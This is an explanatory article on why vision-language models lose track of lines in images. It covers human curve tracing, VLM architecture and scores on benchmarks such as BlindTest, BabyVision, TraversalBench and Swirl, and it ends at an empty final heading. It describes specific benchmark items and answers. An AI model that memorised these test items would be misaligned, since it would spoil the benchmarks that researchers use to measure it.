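# Why vision-language models lose track of lines in images and still answer with confidence

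## What does tracing a line require, and how does a vision-language model take in an image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read documents, describe photographs and answer questions about charts. Line tracing means following one selected line or path through an image from a given start to its end, as a technician does with a wiring diagram or a passenger with a transit map. Many VLMs do this badly, and they often report a wrong result as if they had traced the line.

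Suppose a photograph shows five white cables tangled on the floor between a power strip and five lamps, and someone asks which lamp a particular plug feeds. A close-up of the plug shows where its cable begins, and a close-up of a lamp shows that some cable ends there. A square cut from the middle of the tangle shows a few short pieces of white cable that look alike, with no sign of which plug each one leads back to. Answering the question requires following the cable through every piece from the plug to the lamp.

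Roelfsema and Houtkamp (2011), in *Incremental grouping of image elements in vision*, use tangled fishing lines to make the same point, and they attribute the difficulty to transitivity. If piece 1 belongs with piece 2, and piece 2 with piece 3, then piece 1 belongs with piece 3, however far apart they lie. A single link can therefore change the grouping. In one of their illustrations, two patterns differ only in the position of one square, and its position determines whether two other squares belong to the same figure. With the cables, a viewer who gets nineteen out of twenty local connections right can still name the wrong lamp. If the cables had different colors, a viewer could match a red plug end to a red lamp end without following the cable between them.

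### How people trace curves

*Size invariance in curve tracing* (Jolicoeur and Ingleton, 1991) describes the classic experiment on this, which Jolicoeur, Ullman and Mackay ran in 1986. Each display showed two Xs and two curves that never crossed. One X was at the center, where the participant was already looking. The other was either on the same curve, at one of four distances along it, or on the other curve. Participants had to say as fast as they could whether both Xs were on the same curve. The straight-line distance between the Xs was always the same, but people took steadily longer to answer "same" as the distance along the curve increased. Their response times rose at the same rate when the display disappeared after a quarter of a second, so eye movements cannot explain the delay.

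People do this quickly. Tsotsos and Kruijne (2014), in *Cognitive programs*, give the average speed in that experiment as about 40 degrees of visual angle per second, over distances from 2.2 to 8.8 degrees. At that speed, the longest distance took roughly a sixth of a second more than the shortest.

Nearby lines slow tracing down. In a later experiment that Jolicoeur and Ingleton summarize, participants judged whether two dots lay on the same straight line in a field of parallel lines. Each extra bit of distance between the dots added more time when the lines were closer together. When Jolicoeur and Ingleton doubled the size of their own patterns, response times hardly changed. The curve was twice as long, but the nearest distractor line (a line other than the one to be followed) was also twice as far away. They explain this by proposing a window of attention that can widen as long as it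 contains only one curve, and that takes bigger steps when it is wide. Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema (2016), in *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans*, found a similar pattern for simple outlined shapes, at about 22 to 24 milliseconds per step. They also cite work showing that people follow a path through a maze faster if the walls are farther apart.

Roelfsema and Houtkamp describe recordings from monkeys that had to find which of two circles a curve connected to the point they were looking at. Neurons in the primary visual cortex first responded after about 40 milliseconds, equally to the target curve and the distractor. From about 140 milliseconds, neurons on the target curve fired more strongly, and the increase reached neurons farther along the curve later than those near its start. In this process, which Roelfsema and Houtkamp call incremental grouping,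 raised activity acts as a label that spreads from each piece of the curve to the next connected one. Base grouping, by contrast, is fast and works across the whole scene at once, but covers only combinations of features that particular neurons are tuned to. It makes some contours stand out, such as a string of aligned dashes among randomly turned ones, but not several similar curves side by side, because the neurons for all their pieces are active together.

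*How the visual brain can learn to parse images* (Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with monkeys in which two curves came close together at one point. Narrowing the gap delayed the raised activity only on the part of the curve beyond that point. A process that works along the line in order should produce this pattern.

It is less certain that attention stays on the whole traced stretch. In *Does attention move or spread during mental curve tracing?*, Crundall, Dewhurst and Underwood (2008) had people trace one of two intertwined lines and sometimes changed the display during the trace, most often near the top of the target line. Participants missed the change more often when it came late, which suggests that attention had moved on from the part already traced. On both accounts, whether attention spreads along the line or moves along it, the tracer has a current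 position, finds where the line continues from there, and repeats this until the line ends.

Given time, people also make very few mistakes. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people to list the eight colored dots on a spiral in order. Accuracy was 100.0% when the spiral's turns were far apart and 98.6% when they were close together.

### From pixels to text

Most VLMs connect three networks in sequence: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. For example, Gemma 3, an open model from Google, takes in an image of 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into square patches of 14 × 14 pixels, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). This gives a 64 × 64 grid, or 4,096 patches. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers.

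The encoder is a transformer, a network made of stacked layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every patch's vector with a weighted mix of information from the other patches. Related patches can get large weights even if they are at opposite edges of the image. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, the vectors capture both local detail and global structure after the last layer. The vector for a patch in the middle of the tangle may therefore encode a white diagonal edge and something about the cables around it. How much it encodes about where that particular cable came from has to be determined by experiment.

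Vision-language models usually reduce the number of vectors before passing them to the language model. Gemma 3 averages neighboring vectors down to a 16 × 16 grid, so 256 "visual tokens" represent the image and each one covers 56 × 56 pixels. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Alibaba, describes a smaller reduction, in which a small network compresses each block of 2 × 2 vectors into one. With patches of 16 pixels, each token covers 32 × 32 pixels. Google's newer Gemma 4 models cap the number of visual tokens at one of five values from 70 to 1,120, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Two cables 20 pixels apart will often fall within a single token. One vector can describe both cables and their directions, but the model must have learned to distinguish them.

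Some models, such as the 12-billion-parameter "unified" version of Gemma 4, have no separate encoder. According to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), each of this model's visual tokens covers 48 × 48 pixels and passes through only a lightweight projection before reaching the language model, so the language model does nearly all the visual processing.

The projector converts the visual vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then handles them in its context like text tokens (words or pieces of words), as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for the Qwen 2.5 VL models. The image tokens usually come before the question, an arrangement that *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out formally. The language model passes this sequence through its own attention layers and predicts the answer one token at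 a time, adding each token to the sequence before predicting the next. Qwen3-VL has two refinements that could matter for lines. It encodes the horizontal and vertical position of every visual token, and it adds features from three depths of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model, so that some low-level detail bypasses the later encoder layers.

Parts of this design suit tracing. The whole image stays available while the model writes. Attention can relate the plug to a lamp across the room in a single layer, whereas the visual cortex has to pass its signal along in small steps, at least when curves are closely packed. The written text can also record the route, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A model that has just written "passes the red dot" can use those words to look up what follows the red dot.

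The design has no built-in operation that moves along a line. The number of layers is fixed. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists 24 vision layers and 28 text layers for the smallest Qwen3-VL model, which uses the same 24 vision layers for a long cable as for a short one. People take longer to trace longer curves. Tracing is still possible with a fixed number of layers. If each layer joined neighboring stretches of cable in pairs, twelve layers would be enough to link 4,096 pieces, as many as there are patches in Gemma 3's grid. But the model would have to learn such a procedure in training. According to *A failure of Imagination*, the encoder of Qwen 2.5 VL starts with training in the style of CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match images with their captions. Captions rarely depend on which cable goes to which lamp.

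In the standard pipeline, the encoder processes the image without access to the question, so it cannot treat the cable being asked about differently from the others. The language model's causal mask then lets each position draw only on earlier positions, so if the image comes first, the question cannot influence the visual tokens. The model therefore has no direct counterpart to the raised activity that marks the target curve in a monkey's cortex. It has to pick out the right cable at the question and answer positions, by attending to image tokens in which that cable is not marked. Putting the question before the image eases this problem in the language model but changes nothing in the encoder.

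### What the tests ask for, and how researchers score them

Researchers use the word "tracing" for several tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

The simplest line-tracing task is to follow a drawn line and name what is at its end. Berman and Deng (2025) built such a test, Circuit Connections, in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*. The model gets a drawing of a circuit board with wires and 4 to 10 components, and must say which component a given port connects to. In one version, all the wires are the same color. In another, each wire has its own color, so a model can answer by matching the colors at its two ends. A model that does well only on that version is probably not following the wire. The human baseline, from a single evaluator, was 99.5%.

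A model can name the correct endpoint by guessing, without tracing the line. Other researchers therefore place markers along the line and ask for all of them in order. *TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) uses a path of straight segments with a colored symbol at each corner. Hong and colleagues put colored dots on wires and spirals. The model's list of markers shows where its trace went wrong, and can reveal a path switch, in which the model starts on the right line and continues on a neighboring one.

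Finding a route through a maze or a map also requires planning, because there is no given line to follow. The model has to choose among branches and avoid dead ends, and more than one route may be valid. It can fail by misreading the walls or by planning poorly, and the final answer alone often does not show which. Some mazes can also be solved without tracing a path in the image, if the model can copy the grid correctly into text and solve it as a text puzzle.

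Finally, a test may require only deciding whether two points are connected, as in the 1986 experiment. Connection is a topological property, meaning that bending or stretching the figure does not change it. The answer is yes or no and does not describe the route.

Marker lists are commonly scored in two ways. Exact-match accuracy is the share of answers in which the whole sequence is correct, and token-level accuracy is the share of individual positions that are correct. Suppose the correct order is red, green, blue, yellow, purple, and a model answers red, green, orange, black, white. Its exact-match accuracy is 0%, and its token-level accuracy is 40% because two of the five positions are right. If the model then lists a second five-marker path perfectly, its exact-match accuracy over both paths is 50% and its token-level accuracy is 70%.

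The gap can be much wider. On TraversalBench, Petrova and colleagues measured 46.5% token-level accuracy and 12.8% exact match for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the gap arises because errors compound along a path. A model that got each step right 95% of the time, independently, would complete a nine-step path only 63% of the time. Under token-level accuracy, a model that skips one marker and then continues correctly can lose credit for every later position. As a middle ground, Hong and colleagues use prefix accuracy, the share of traces that are still entirely correct after a given number of markers.

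Any score also needs to be compared with chance level, the accuracy of blind guessing. Chance is 50% for a yes-or-no question with balanced answers. For Circuit Connections, Berman and Deng give 14.29%, or one in seven, because the average number of components is seven. (Averaging the odds over each possible number of components gives a slightly higher figure, 15.7%.) If the task is to list nine markers in order and the first is given, someone who knew the other eight and ordered them at random would be right once in 40,320 tries on average. A score of 55% is therefore barely above chance on a yes-or-no connectedness test but well above it on a wiring diagram.

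## How often do models fail to follow a line, and how has that changed since 2024?

In 2024, leading vision-language models miscounted the colored routes between two stations on a toy subway map about half the time. By the summer of 2026, the best models scored close to adults on a broader test of simple visual puzzles, with the help of code they wrote and ran. Few published scores isolate line tracing, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from following lines better.

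### BlindTest: counting paths on a subway map

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four models that led the rankings at the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its benchmark, BlindTest, has seven tasks that require almost no knowledge of the world, such as deciding whether two circles overlap or naming the letter inside a red oval. The four models averaged 58.07% accuracy, compared with 24% for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 77.84%. The researchers expected people to score 100%.

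The task closest to line tracing uses 180 simplified subway maps. Each map has four stations, with one, two or three single-color paths leaving each station. The model has to count the paths that connect two given stations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 58.19% of the time, GPT-4o 53.19%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 53.13% and Claude 3 Sonnet 31.11%. Claude 3 Sonnet did no better than random guessing, which would be right 33.33% of the time.

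Accuracy fell steeply on busier maps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93.33% on the simplest maps, 58.33% with two paths per station and 22.91% with three. Several paths are harder to follow than one, but part of this drop may come from models answering "one" by default. The question always concerns two connected stations, so "one" is always correct on the simplest maps. A model that always gave that answer would get all of those right without looking at the image, and would do worse as the number of paths grew. Even so, the weakest model scored only 20% on the simplest maps.

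In another BlindTest task, models count how many times a red line and a blue line touch. Each line has a single bend, and the answer is zero, one or two. Across 1,800 images, the four models averaged 56.84% accuracy, from 41.61% for GPT-4o to 75.36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model that often misses a crossing between two lines of different colors will probably have trouble following one of them through it.

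The subway task is an imperfect test of tracing because a model can count the colors that appear at both stations without following the paths between them. The answer is also a number, which can be right even if the model followed the wrong paths.

### Circuit Connections: what happens without color

Berman and Deng designed Circuit Connections, their wiring-diagram test, partly as a refinement of the subway task. In April and May 2025, they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o4-mini and eight open models, and added OpenAI's o3 on the standard version. The prompt included two solved examples and explained that wires never change color and never turn where they cross another wire, so the models' errors are unlikely to come from misunderstanding the instructions.

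The test also has a standard version, in which each wire gets one of five colors at random, so several wires can share a color. The human evaluator scored 99.5% on this version, which has 200 drawings. The single-color and unique-color versions have 125 drawings each.

When all wires had the same color, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right component in 27% of the 125 drawings. Blind guessing would get about 14%. The sampling error on the 27% is about four percentage points, so Gemini was probably doing better than blind guessing. Every model except Llama 3.2 beat chance on the standard drawings and improved further when each wire had its own color.

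Color helps even when several wires share the same color, because a model can guess among the components whose wires match the port's color. If a drawing has seven components with one wire each, and each wire's color is drawn at random from five, this strategy would be right about 56% of the time without following any line. A score of 50% on such drawings would therefore be well above the 14% chance level but would not be evidence of tracing.

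To look for signs that models really trace wires, Berman and Deng estimated how the odds of a correct answer changed with each wire crossing and with each additional pixel of straight-line distance between the port and the component. If a model traces, more crossings and greater distance should both lower its odds, especially when it can't rely on color.

The three strongest models roughly fit that prediction. In the single-color drawings, each additional crossing lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51% for o4-mini and 61% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When every wire had its own color, crossings had no statistically significant effect on any of the three. For o4-mini, the effect of distance was also largest in the single-color drawings, smaller in the standard ones and smallest in those with unique colors.

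Most of the weaker models were not clearly less accurate when lines crossed. Many did worse when the component was farther from the port, but so would a model that tends to guess something near the port. Berman and Deng conclude that most of the models cannot trace lines. They leave open whether the top three had a crude tracing ability or just better heuristics.

### Maps and diagrams: when knowledge replaces looking

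Real maps and diagrams allow a different shortcut, because a model may have already learned what they show. *Can MLLMs Guide Me Home?*, by Feng and colleagues, introduced ReasonMap, one of two benchmarks from 2025 that use maps. It has 1,008 questions about high-resolution transit maps from 30 cities. Models generally did worse without the map, but they could still answer some of the questions from prior knowledge. For example, a model trained on enough text about the Paris metro may be able to name the line that serves a station without finding it on the map.

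MapBench, which Xing and colleagues presented in *Can Large Vision Language Models Read Maps Like a Human?* (2025), has more than 1,600 route-finding problems on 100 maps. The model gets two landmarks and writes directions from one to the other. Xing and colleagues found the task hard for the leading models of the time. As with mazes, a wrong answer on either benchmark may come from poor planning rather than from losing track of a line.

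With diagrams, it is hard to tell whether a model has read the arrows. In *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?* (2025), Hou and colleagues asked models about the things in synthetic and real diagrams and about the relations between them. Models identified the things well but did much worse on the relations, which diagrams typically show with lines and arrows. Hou and colleagues attribute much of the models' decent performance to background knowledge. For example, a model that knows foxes eat rabbits can state that relation in a food web without following the arrow. If someone drew the arrow the wrong way round, the model might give the same answer.

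When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a group of more than five overlapping circles in BlindTest, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute this to the five rings of the Olympic logo. Berman and Deng suspect that models similarly rely on familiar layouts in charts, where axes and legends tend to be in predictable places. They cite earlier work in which top models did far worse on a more diverse set of charts than on the standard set. A good score on familiar diagrams is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a wire in an unfamiliar one.

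### BabyVision: five kinds of visual tracking

In *Baby Vision* (January 2026), Chen, Xie and colleagues presented a benchmark of puzzles that depend as little as possible on language and knowledge. They took the question types from textbooks for children under 12 and from developmental tests, then searched the web for similar images. Annotators wrote a question and a worked solution for each suitable image, and two experts had to agree on the answer. The final benchmark contains 388 of about 4,000 candidate images, each with one question.

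Sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree answered all the questions and averaged 94.1%. The preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scored highest among the models, at 49.7%. GPT-5.2 followed with 34.4%, ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 with 30.2%, Grok 4 with 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 14.2%. The best open model, the largest Qwen3-VL, reached 22.2%. All of these models reasoned in text before answering, using the highest effort setting if they had one.

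Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to schoolchildren aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each age group. Only Gemini 3 Pro consistently did better than the three-year-olds, and it was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. All the children came from one school, and 20 questions is a small sample.

Visual tracking, one of the benchmark's four categories, covers lines, paths and trajectories. The table gives accuracy in percent for each of the category's five question types. The published percentages imply the number of questions of each type.

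| Question type | Questions | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4 | Doubao 1.8 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the Lines | 19 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 29.8 | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| Lines Observation | 9 | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Maze | 20 | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 21.7 | 17.5 | 8.3 |
| Metro Map | 12 | 91.7 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 8.3 | 41.7 | 5.6 |
| Recognize Numbers and Letters | 23 | 97.8 | 56.5 | 43.5 | 39.1 | 13.0 | 31.9 |
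| All visual tracking | 83 | 94.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 | 24.1 | 15.7 | 13.7 |

**Connect the Lines** asks the model to follow a continuous line. Every model got fewer than a third of these questions right. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model overall, scored 13.2%, while Kimi-VL-A3B, a small open model that came last overall among the twelve main models, scored 24.6%. Guessing may explain much of this. In one BabyVision puzzle, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three colored trash bins. Random pairing, with each bin used once, would get all three right one time in six. Gemini 3 Pro described a detailed route for the cup ("It curves down and forms the outermost path") but swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. Chen and colleagues attribute the mistake to the model switching lines at a crossing.

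Lines Observation also involves curves that cross, but the results are very different. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, while eight of the other ten models got nothing right. Chen and colleagues interpret the zeros as a complete inability to trace curves through intersections. However, the task has only nine questions, so each is worth 11 percentage points, and Gemini's score amounts to seven or eight correct answers. The contrast with Connect the Lines is still too large to dismiss. The model that did best on one task scored below several much weaker models on the other, so neither score is a general measure of line tracing.

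**Maze** was hard for every model. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 30.0%. The smallest Qwen3-VL model in the comparison scored 28.3%, while the largest scored only 11.7%.

In **Metro Map**, models must find the shortest route between two stations. Gemini 3 Pro scored 58.3%, GPT-5.2 and Doubao 1.8 both scored 41.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.6%. The leading models did better here than on mazes, which might be because they can name stations along the route, while the middle of a bare line has nothing to name. Adults found Metro Map the second-hardest of the five types, so its questions are not simply easier.

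In **Recognize Numbers and Letters**, models must identify the characters that belong in blanks in the picture. Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.5%, and Step3, an open model that scored only 14.7% overall, reached 53.6%. Models get a lot of practice reading characters in training, so this type may depend less on tracing than the others do.

Model size made little difference to tracking. The Qwen3-VL versions that reason before answering scored 14.9% with 4 billion parameters, 10.8% with 8 billion, 8.8% with 32 billion and 16.9% with 235 billion. Across the whole benchmark, the largest model had a clearer lead over the smallest, 22.2% to 14.6%.

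### Scores since January 2026

Scores on BabyVision rose quickly over the following months. Alibaba Cloud lists two figures for Qwen3.5-397B, 52.3% and 43.3%, presumably with and without the ability to run code. The higher figure exceeds Gemini 3 Pro's 49.7%.

The clearest evidence that models have improved without code is a comparison that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published with Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. Without a code interpreter, the new model scored 65.7%, up from 28.9% for Qwen3.6-27B, its predecessor of the same size, and more than any model in January. With a code interpreter, it scored 85.6%. The larger Qwen3.7-Plus scored 64.7% without code but only 70.4% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.6% without code, even lower than Opus 4.5 in January.

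In July, the Chinese developer Kimi (2026) had published scores for five models that could run Python code:

| Model | BabyVision with Python (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2 |

At 90.5%, Claude Fable 5 is less than four points below the adult average. This is a large change in six months, but the January scores and these ones measure different things. Claude went from 12.6% with Opus 4.6 to 81.2% with Opus 4.8, but the tools changed as well as the model. The 20-point gap between the two Qwen3.8-27B scores suggests that code can account for a good part of such a jump. A model with Python can crop and enlarge the image or run a search algorithm on its pixels, so the program may do the tracing instead of the model.

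These are also overall scores, and tracking makes up only 83 of the 388 questions. A model could fail every tracking question and still score 78.6%, so Qwen3.8-27B's 65.7% without code doesn't show that it has any tracking ability. Claude Fable 5's score of 90.5% leaves about 37 wrong answers. Even if all of them were in tracking, the model would have got about 55% of those questions right, more than Gemini 3 Pro's 43.4%. But the 37 errors could include all 28 questions in Connect the Lines and Lines Observation.

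Such a lopsided result is unlikely, because in January each of the twelve main models had a tracking score within 15 points of its overall score. If that still holds, Claude Fable 5 with Python gets at least three quarters of the tracking questions right. A breakdown by question type would settle this, and it would be most useful for the same model with and without code.

Newer results on the wire-tracing task are also hard to isolate. Wizwand's *Vision Reasoning on Tunnel Vision, BabyVision, and TRACER-Bench*, a leaderboard from May 2026, combines three benchmarks into one score. People score 98.3, GPT-5.2 scores 61.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 56.4. Several open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters score around 30. The models were still far behind people that spring, but a combined score doesn't show how they would do on single-color wires.

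The strongest models of late 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and Gemini 4) appear to have no public scores on BabyVision or on a dedicated line-tracing test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games. These scores suggest great general ability, but that is not enough to infer that the model can trace lines, since in January models with excellent scores on expert-level questions did worse than three-year-olds on BabyVision.

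Related tests suggest that vision has continued to improve. On Blueprint-Bench 2, Gemini 4 Carbon matches the human score for working out which rooms connect, although this task has no drawn line to follow. Chartography, a benchmark from the AI testing and training data company Surge AI, uses specialist charts. Some involve following lines, as in survival curves, or bands of varying width that show flows, as in Sankey diagrams. Gemini 4 Argon scores 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra 71%, far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 45%. The questions also require knowledge of the field and several steps of reasoning, so a wrong answer may not be caused by losing track of a line. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol fails more than half of these questions, even though it had scored 88.9% on BabyVision with Python.

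## What makes a model leave the right path?

Two groups of researchers made drawings to answer this question, and they emphasize different causes. Petrova and colleagues found that models mostly go wrong where a path crosses itself. Hong and colleagues used drawings with no crossings, and models still went wrong, often by moving onto a nearby line.

### Paths that cross themselves

TraversalBench, a benchmark by Petrova and colleagues, has 6,192 drawings, each showing a single path with 9 to 17 corners and a symbol at every corner. The prompt gives the starting symbol and the number of symbols to list. The models did worse and sometimes timed out when the prompt left out that number.

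Besides the number of corners, the researchers varied how often the path crosses itself, from 0 to 12 times, and its tortuosity, which is the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. Tortuosity is 1 for a straight line and almost 9 for the most winding paths in the set. The drawings cover most combinations of crossings and tortuosity, so their effects can be separated. Another 6,200 drawings add distractor lines, gray spurs beside the path, and the prompt includes an instruction to ignore them.

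The table gives the scores on the drawings without distractors.

| Model | Exact match (%) | Token-level accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 82.3 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, automatic reasoning | 81.4 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2 | 89.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 24.5 | 62.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.8 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 8.2 | 41.9 |

More than 50 points separate GPT-5.4 from the next model. Petrova and colleagues did not run a human study, but they correctly solved eight of the harder examples themselves.

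Crossings reduced accuracy the most. In a regression that pooled the models, exact match was 29 to 49 points lower on paths with crossings than on paths without them, depending on the number of crossings. Crossings lowered token-level accuracy by 15 to 34 points, while winding lowered it by 2 to 14 and extra corners by 2 to 6.

To find where the errors happen, the researchers lined up the answers at the point where each path first crosses itself. Accuracy was fairly stable up to the crossing and then dropped sharply. Paths without crossings did not show this drop at the same position in the list, so position alone does not explain it. The stronger models made an isolated mistake in an otherwise good list, while the weaker models' accuracy fell further and their answers often stayed wrong afterwards.

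Some models make more errors on paths that cross themselves even before they reach the first crossing. Claude Opus 4.6 listed every symbol up to that point correctly in 74.9% of cases, compared with 87.1% for stretches of the same length on paths that never cross. The figures were 72.9% and 82.7% for Qwen3-VL 32B, and 96.6% and 99.5% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning showed almost no difference. Taking the wrong exit from a crossing cannot explain these early errors. One possible reason is that a path has to double back to cross itself, which can bring later parts of it close to the beginning. Petrova and colleagues did not test this, but it would mean that part of the effect attributed to crossings comes from trouble with neighboring lines.

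The gray spurs lowered accuracy less than crossings did, and in a different pattern. Accuracy dipped at the first spur and kept declining as the model passed more.

The direction of the path also matters. In a smaller set of drawings, the path ran through rows or columns in one of four orders. Models generally did better when it ran left to right along rows and then down, or down columns from left to right, and worse when it moved from right to left, especially down columns. English text runs from left to right, so models may get some symbols right by listing them in reading order instead of following the line.

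GPT-5.4 was hardly affected by this test, with 98.7% token-level accuracy overall, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 63.9% and Qwen3-VL 32B 67.8%. Claude and Qwen each lost about 21 points between the drawings with the fewest rows or columns and those with the most. More rows or columns put more stretches of line side by side, so the drop again suggests that these models have trouble with neighboring stretches.

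Reading order does not explain the effect of crossings. When the researchers controlled for whether the path ran from left to right overall, the effect of crossings on exact match changed by less than one point.

### How small errors add up

Errors compound over a trace. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, it will complete about 66% of eight-step traces (0.95 to the eighth power) but only 21% of 30-step traces.

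The same calculation gives estimates that are too low for TraversalBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning had a token-level accuracy of 94.9%. If its errors were independent, it would get a nine-symbol path completely right 62% of the time (0.949 to the ninth power). Its actual exact-match rate was 82.3%. The nine-symbol estimate is only an illustration, since paths have up to 17 symbols, but longer paths would lower the estimate and widen the gap.

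Errors cluster in a few paths. At 94.9% accuracy, about 46 of the 900 positions in 100 nine-symbol paths are wrong. If those errors were independent, about 38 paths would contain an error, with little more than one error each. In fact, only about 18 did, with an average of 2.6 errors each. The gap is much larger for weaker models. If its errors were independent, Claude Opus 4.6 would list all nine symbols correctly about 0.1% of the time, but it did so 12.8% of the time.

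Errors cluster partly because one wrong turn can make every later position wrong, and partly because some drawings are much harder than others. Token-level accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how likely a model is to take the next step correctly, and exact match gives a better estimate. A model that completes 82.3% of nine-symbol paths, with the first symbol given, must get about 97.6% of steps right on average. That average combines open stretches and crossings, which have different success rates.

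### Wires that never cross

Hong and colleagues adapted Circuit Connections, Berman and Deng's wiring-diagram test, by drawing all the wires in one color and removing every crossing and overlap. The model has to list the colored dots on a given wire and name the component at the end. The test has 50 drawings with 354 wires in total, and each model took the whole test three times.

| Model | Correct (%) | Path switches (% of errors) | Wrong starts (% of errors) |
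|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7 | 42 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.5 | 40 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.8 | 54 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 28.4 | 46 | 35 |
| GLM-4.6V | 24.6 | 41 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.5 | 42 | 41 |

Path switches made up 40% to 54% of the errors. To count as one, an answer had to start correctly and then give the color of a nearby dot on another wire. It also had to continue along that wire for at least two dots or name the component at its end. A model guessing colors would rarely meet this definition, so these errors are good evidence that models move from one wire to another.

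A model that gets the first dot wrong may have misread the port number or picked the wrong wire at the port, so its answer is weak evidence of how well it follows a line. Among the traces that began with the right dot, Gemini 3 Flash completed 80%, GPT-5.4 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 20%.

These results show that models can lose a line without any crossing. The researchers did not vary the spacing in the circuits, so the results don't establish how close another wire has to be for this to happen.

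### Spirals with tighter and tighter turns

For that, Hong and colleagues designed Swirl, their test with eight differently colored dots on a spiral. The model lists the dots from the center outward. The line's length and thickness stay the same, but the number of turns rises from about 1.6 at low density to about 2 at moderate density and 2.5 at high density, which brings neighboring turns closer together. The table shows the percentage of spirals for which the model listed all eight dots in the right order.

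| | Low density | Moderate density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0 | 99.4 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 | 91.0 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7 | 69.3 | 20.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 8.7 |
| GLM-4.6V | 87.0 | 13.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.3 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The human figures come from ten people who each traced 50 spirals at every density. They had 20 seconds per spiral and took 11.3 seconds on average at high density.

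At high density, most models' errors were jumps to the next turn of the spiral. The model traced the line correctly up to some dot, then named the dot directly outward from it instead of the next one along the line. These jumps accounted for about 53 of GPT-5.4's 80 errors per 100 spirals, and for 80 of Qwen3-VL-235B's 100. They explain few of the errors made by Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on this test. Only about 3 of its 52 errors were jumps, and 46 fell into the researchers' "other" category.

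Models often lose the path where a spiral's second turn begins. At moderate density, a spiral has about four dots per turn, so the second turn starts at roughly the fifth dot. For Qwen3-VL-235B, 67.3% of traces were still correct after four dots, but only 15.3% were after five. For GLM-4.6V, the figure fell from 69.0% to 17.0%. The models seem to be treating the spiral as two separate rings rather than slipping at random. They list the inner ring correctly, then join the outer one at the wrong place. Some models also describe the spiral as separate rings when they reason in text.

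After the fifth dot, accuracy hardly fell any further. By then the model has few dots left to choose from, because none lies farther out for it to jump to and each color appears only once. The steady accuracy therefore does not mean that the outer turn was easier to follow.

When a model got a spiral wrong in two runs, it gave the same wrong order both times in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. There are 40,320 ways to order eight colors, so random guesses would almost never match. Something about the particular drawing leads the model to the same wrong answer.

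Low image resolution does not appear to be the main problem. Hong and colleagues doubled the width and height of the high-density spirals from 640 to 1,280 pixels. GPT-5.4 went from 20.3% to 22.0%, Gemini 3 Flash from 48.3% to 47.0%, and Kimi K3 from 8.7% to 16.0%. GLM-4.6V reached 4.0%, and the other two stayed at zero. This result counts as evidence only if the companies' services did not shrink the larger images again. The researchers also checked the original images against the patch grid of Qwen3-VL and found no patch that contained two dots. That check is weaker evidence, because Qwen3-VL merges patches in blocks of four before the language model receives them.

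### Is it the nearby line, or just clutter?

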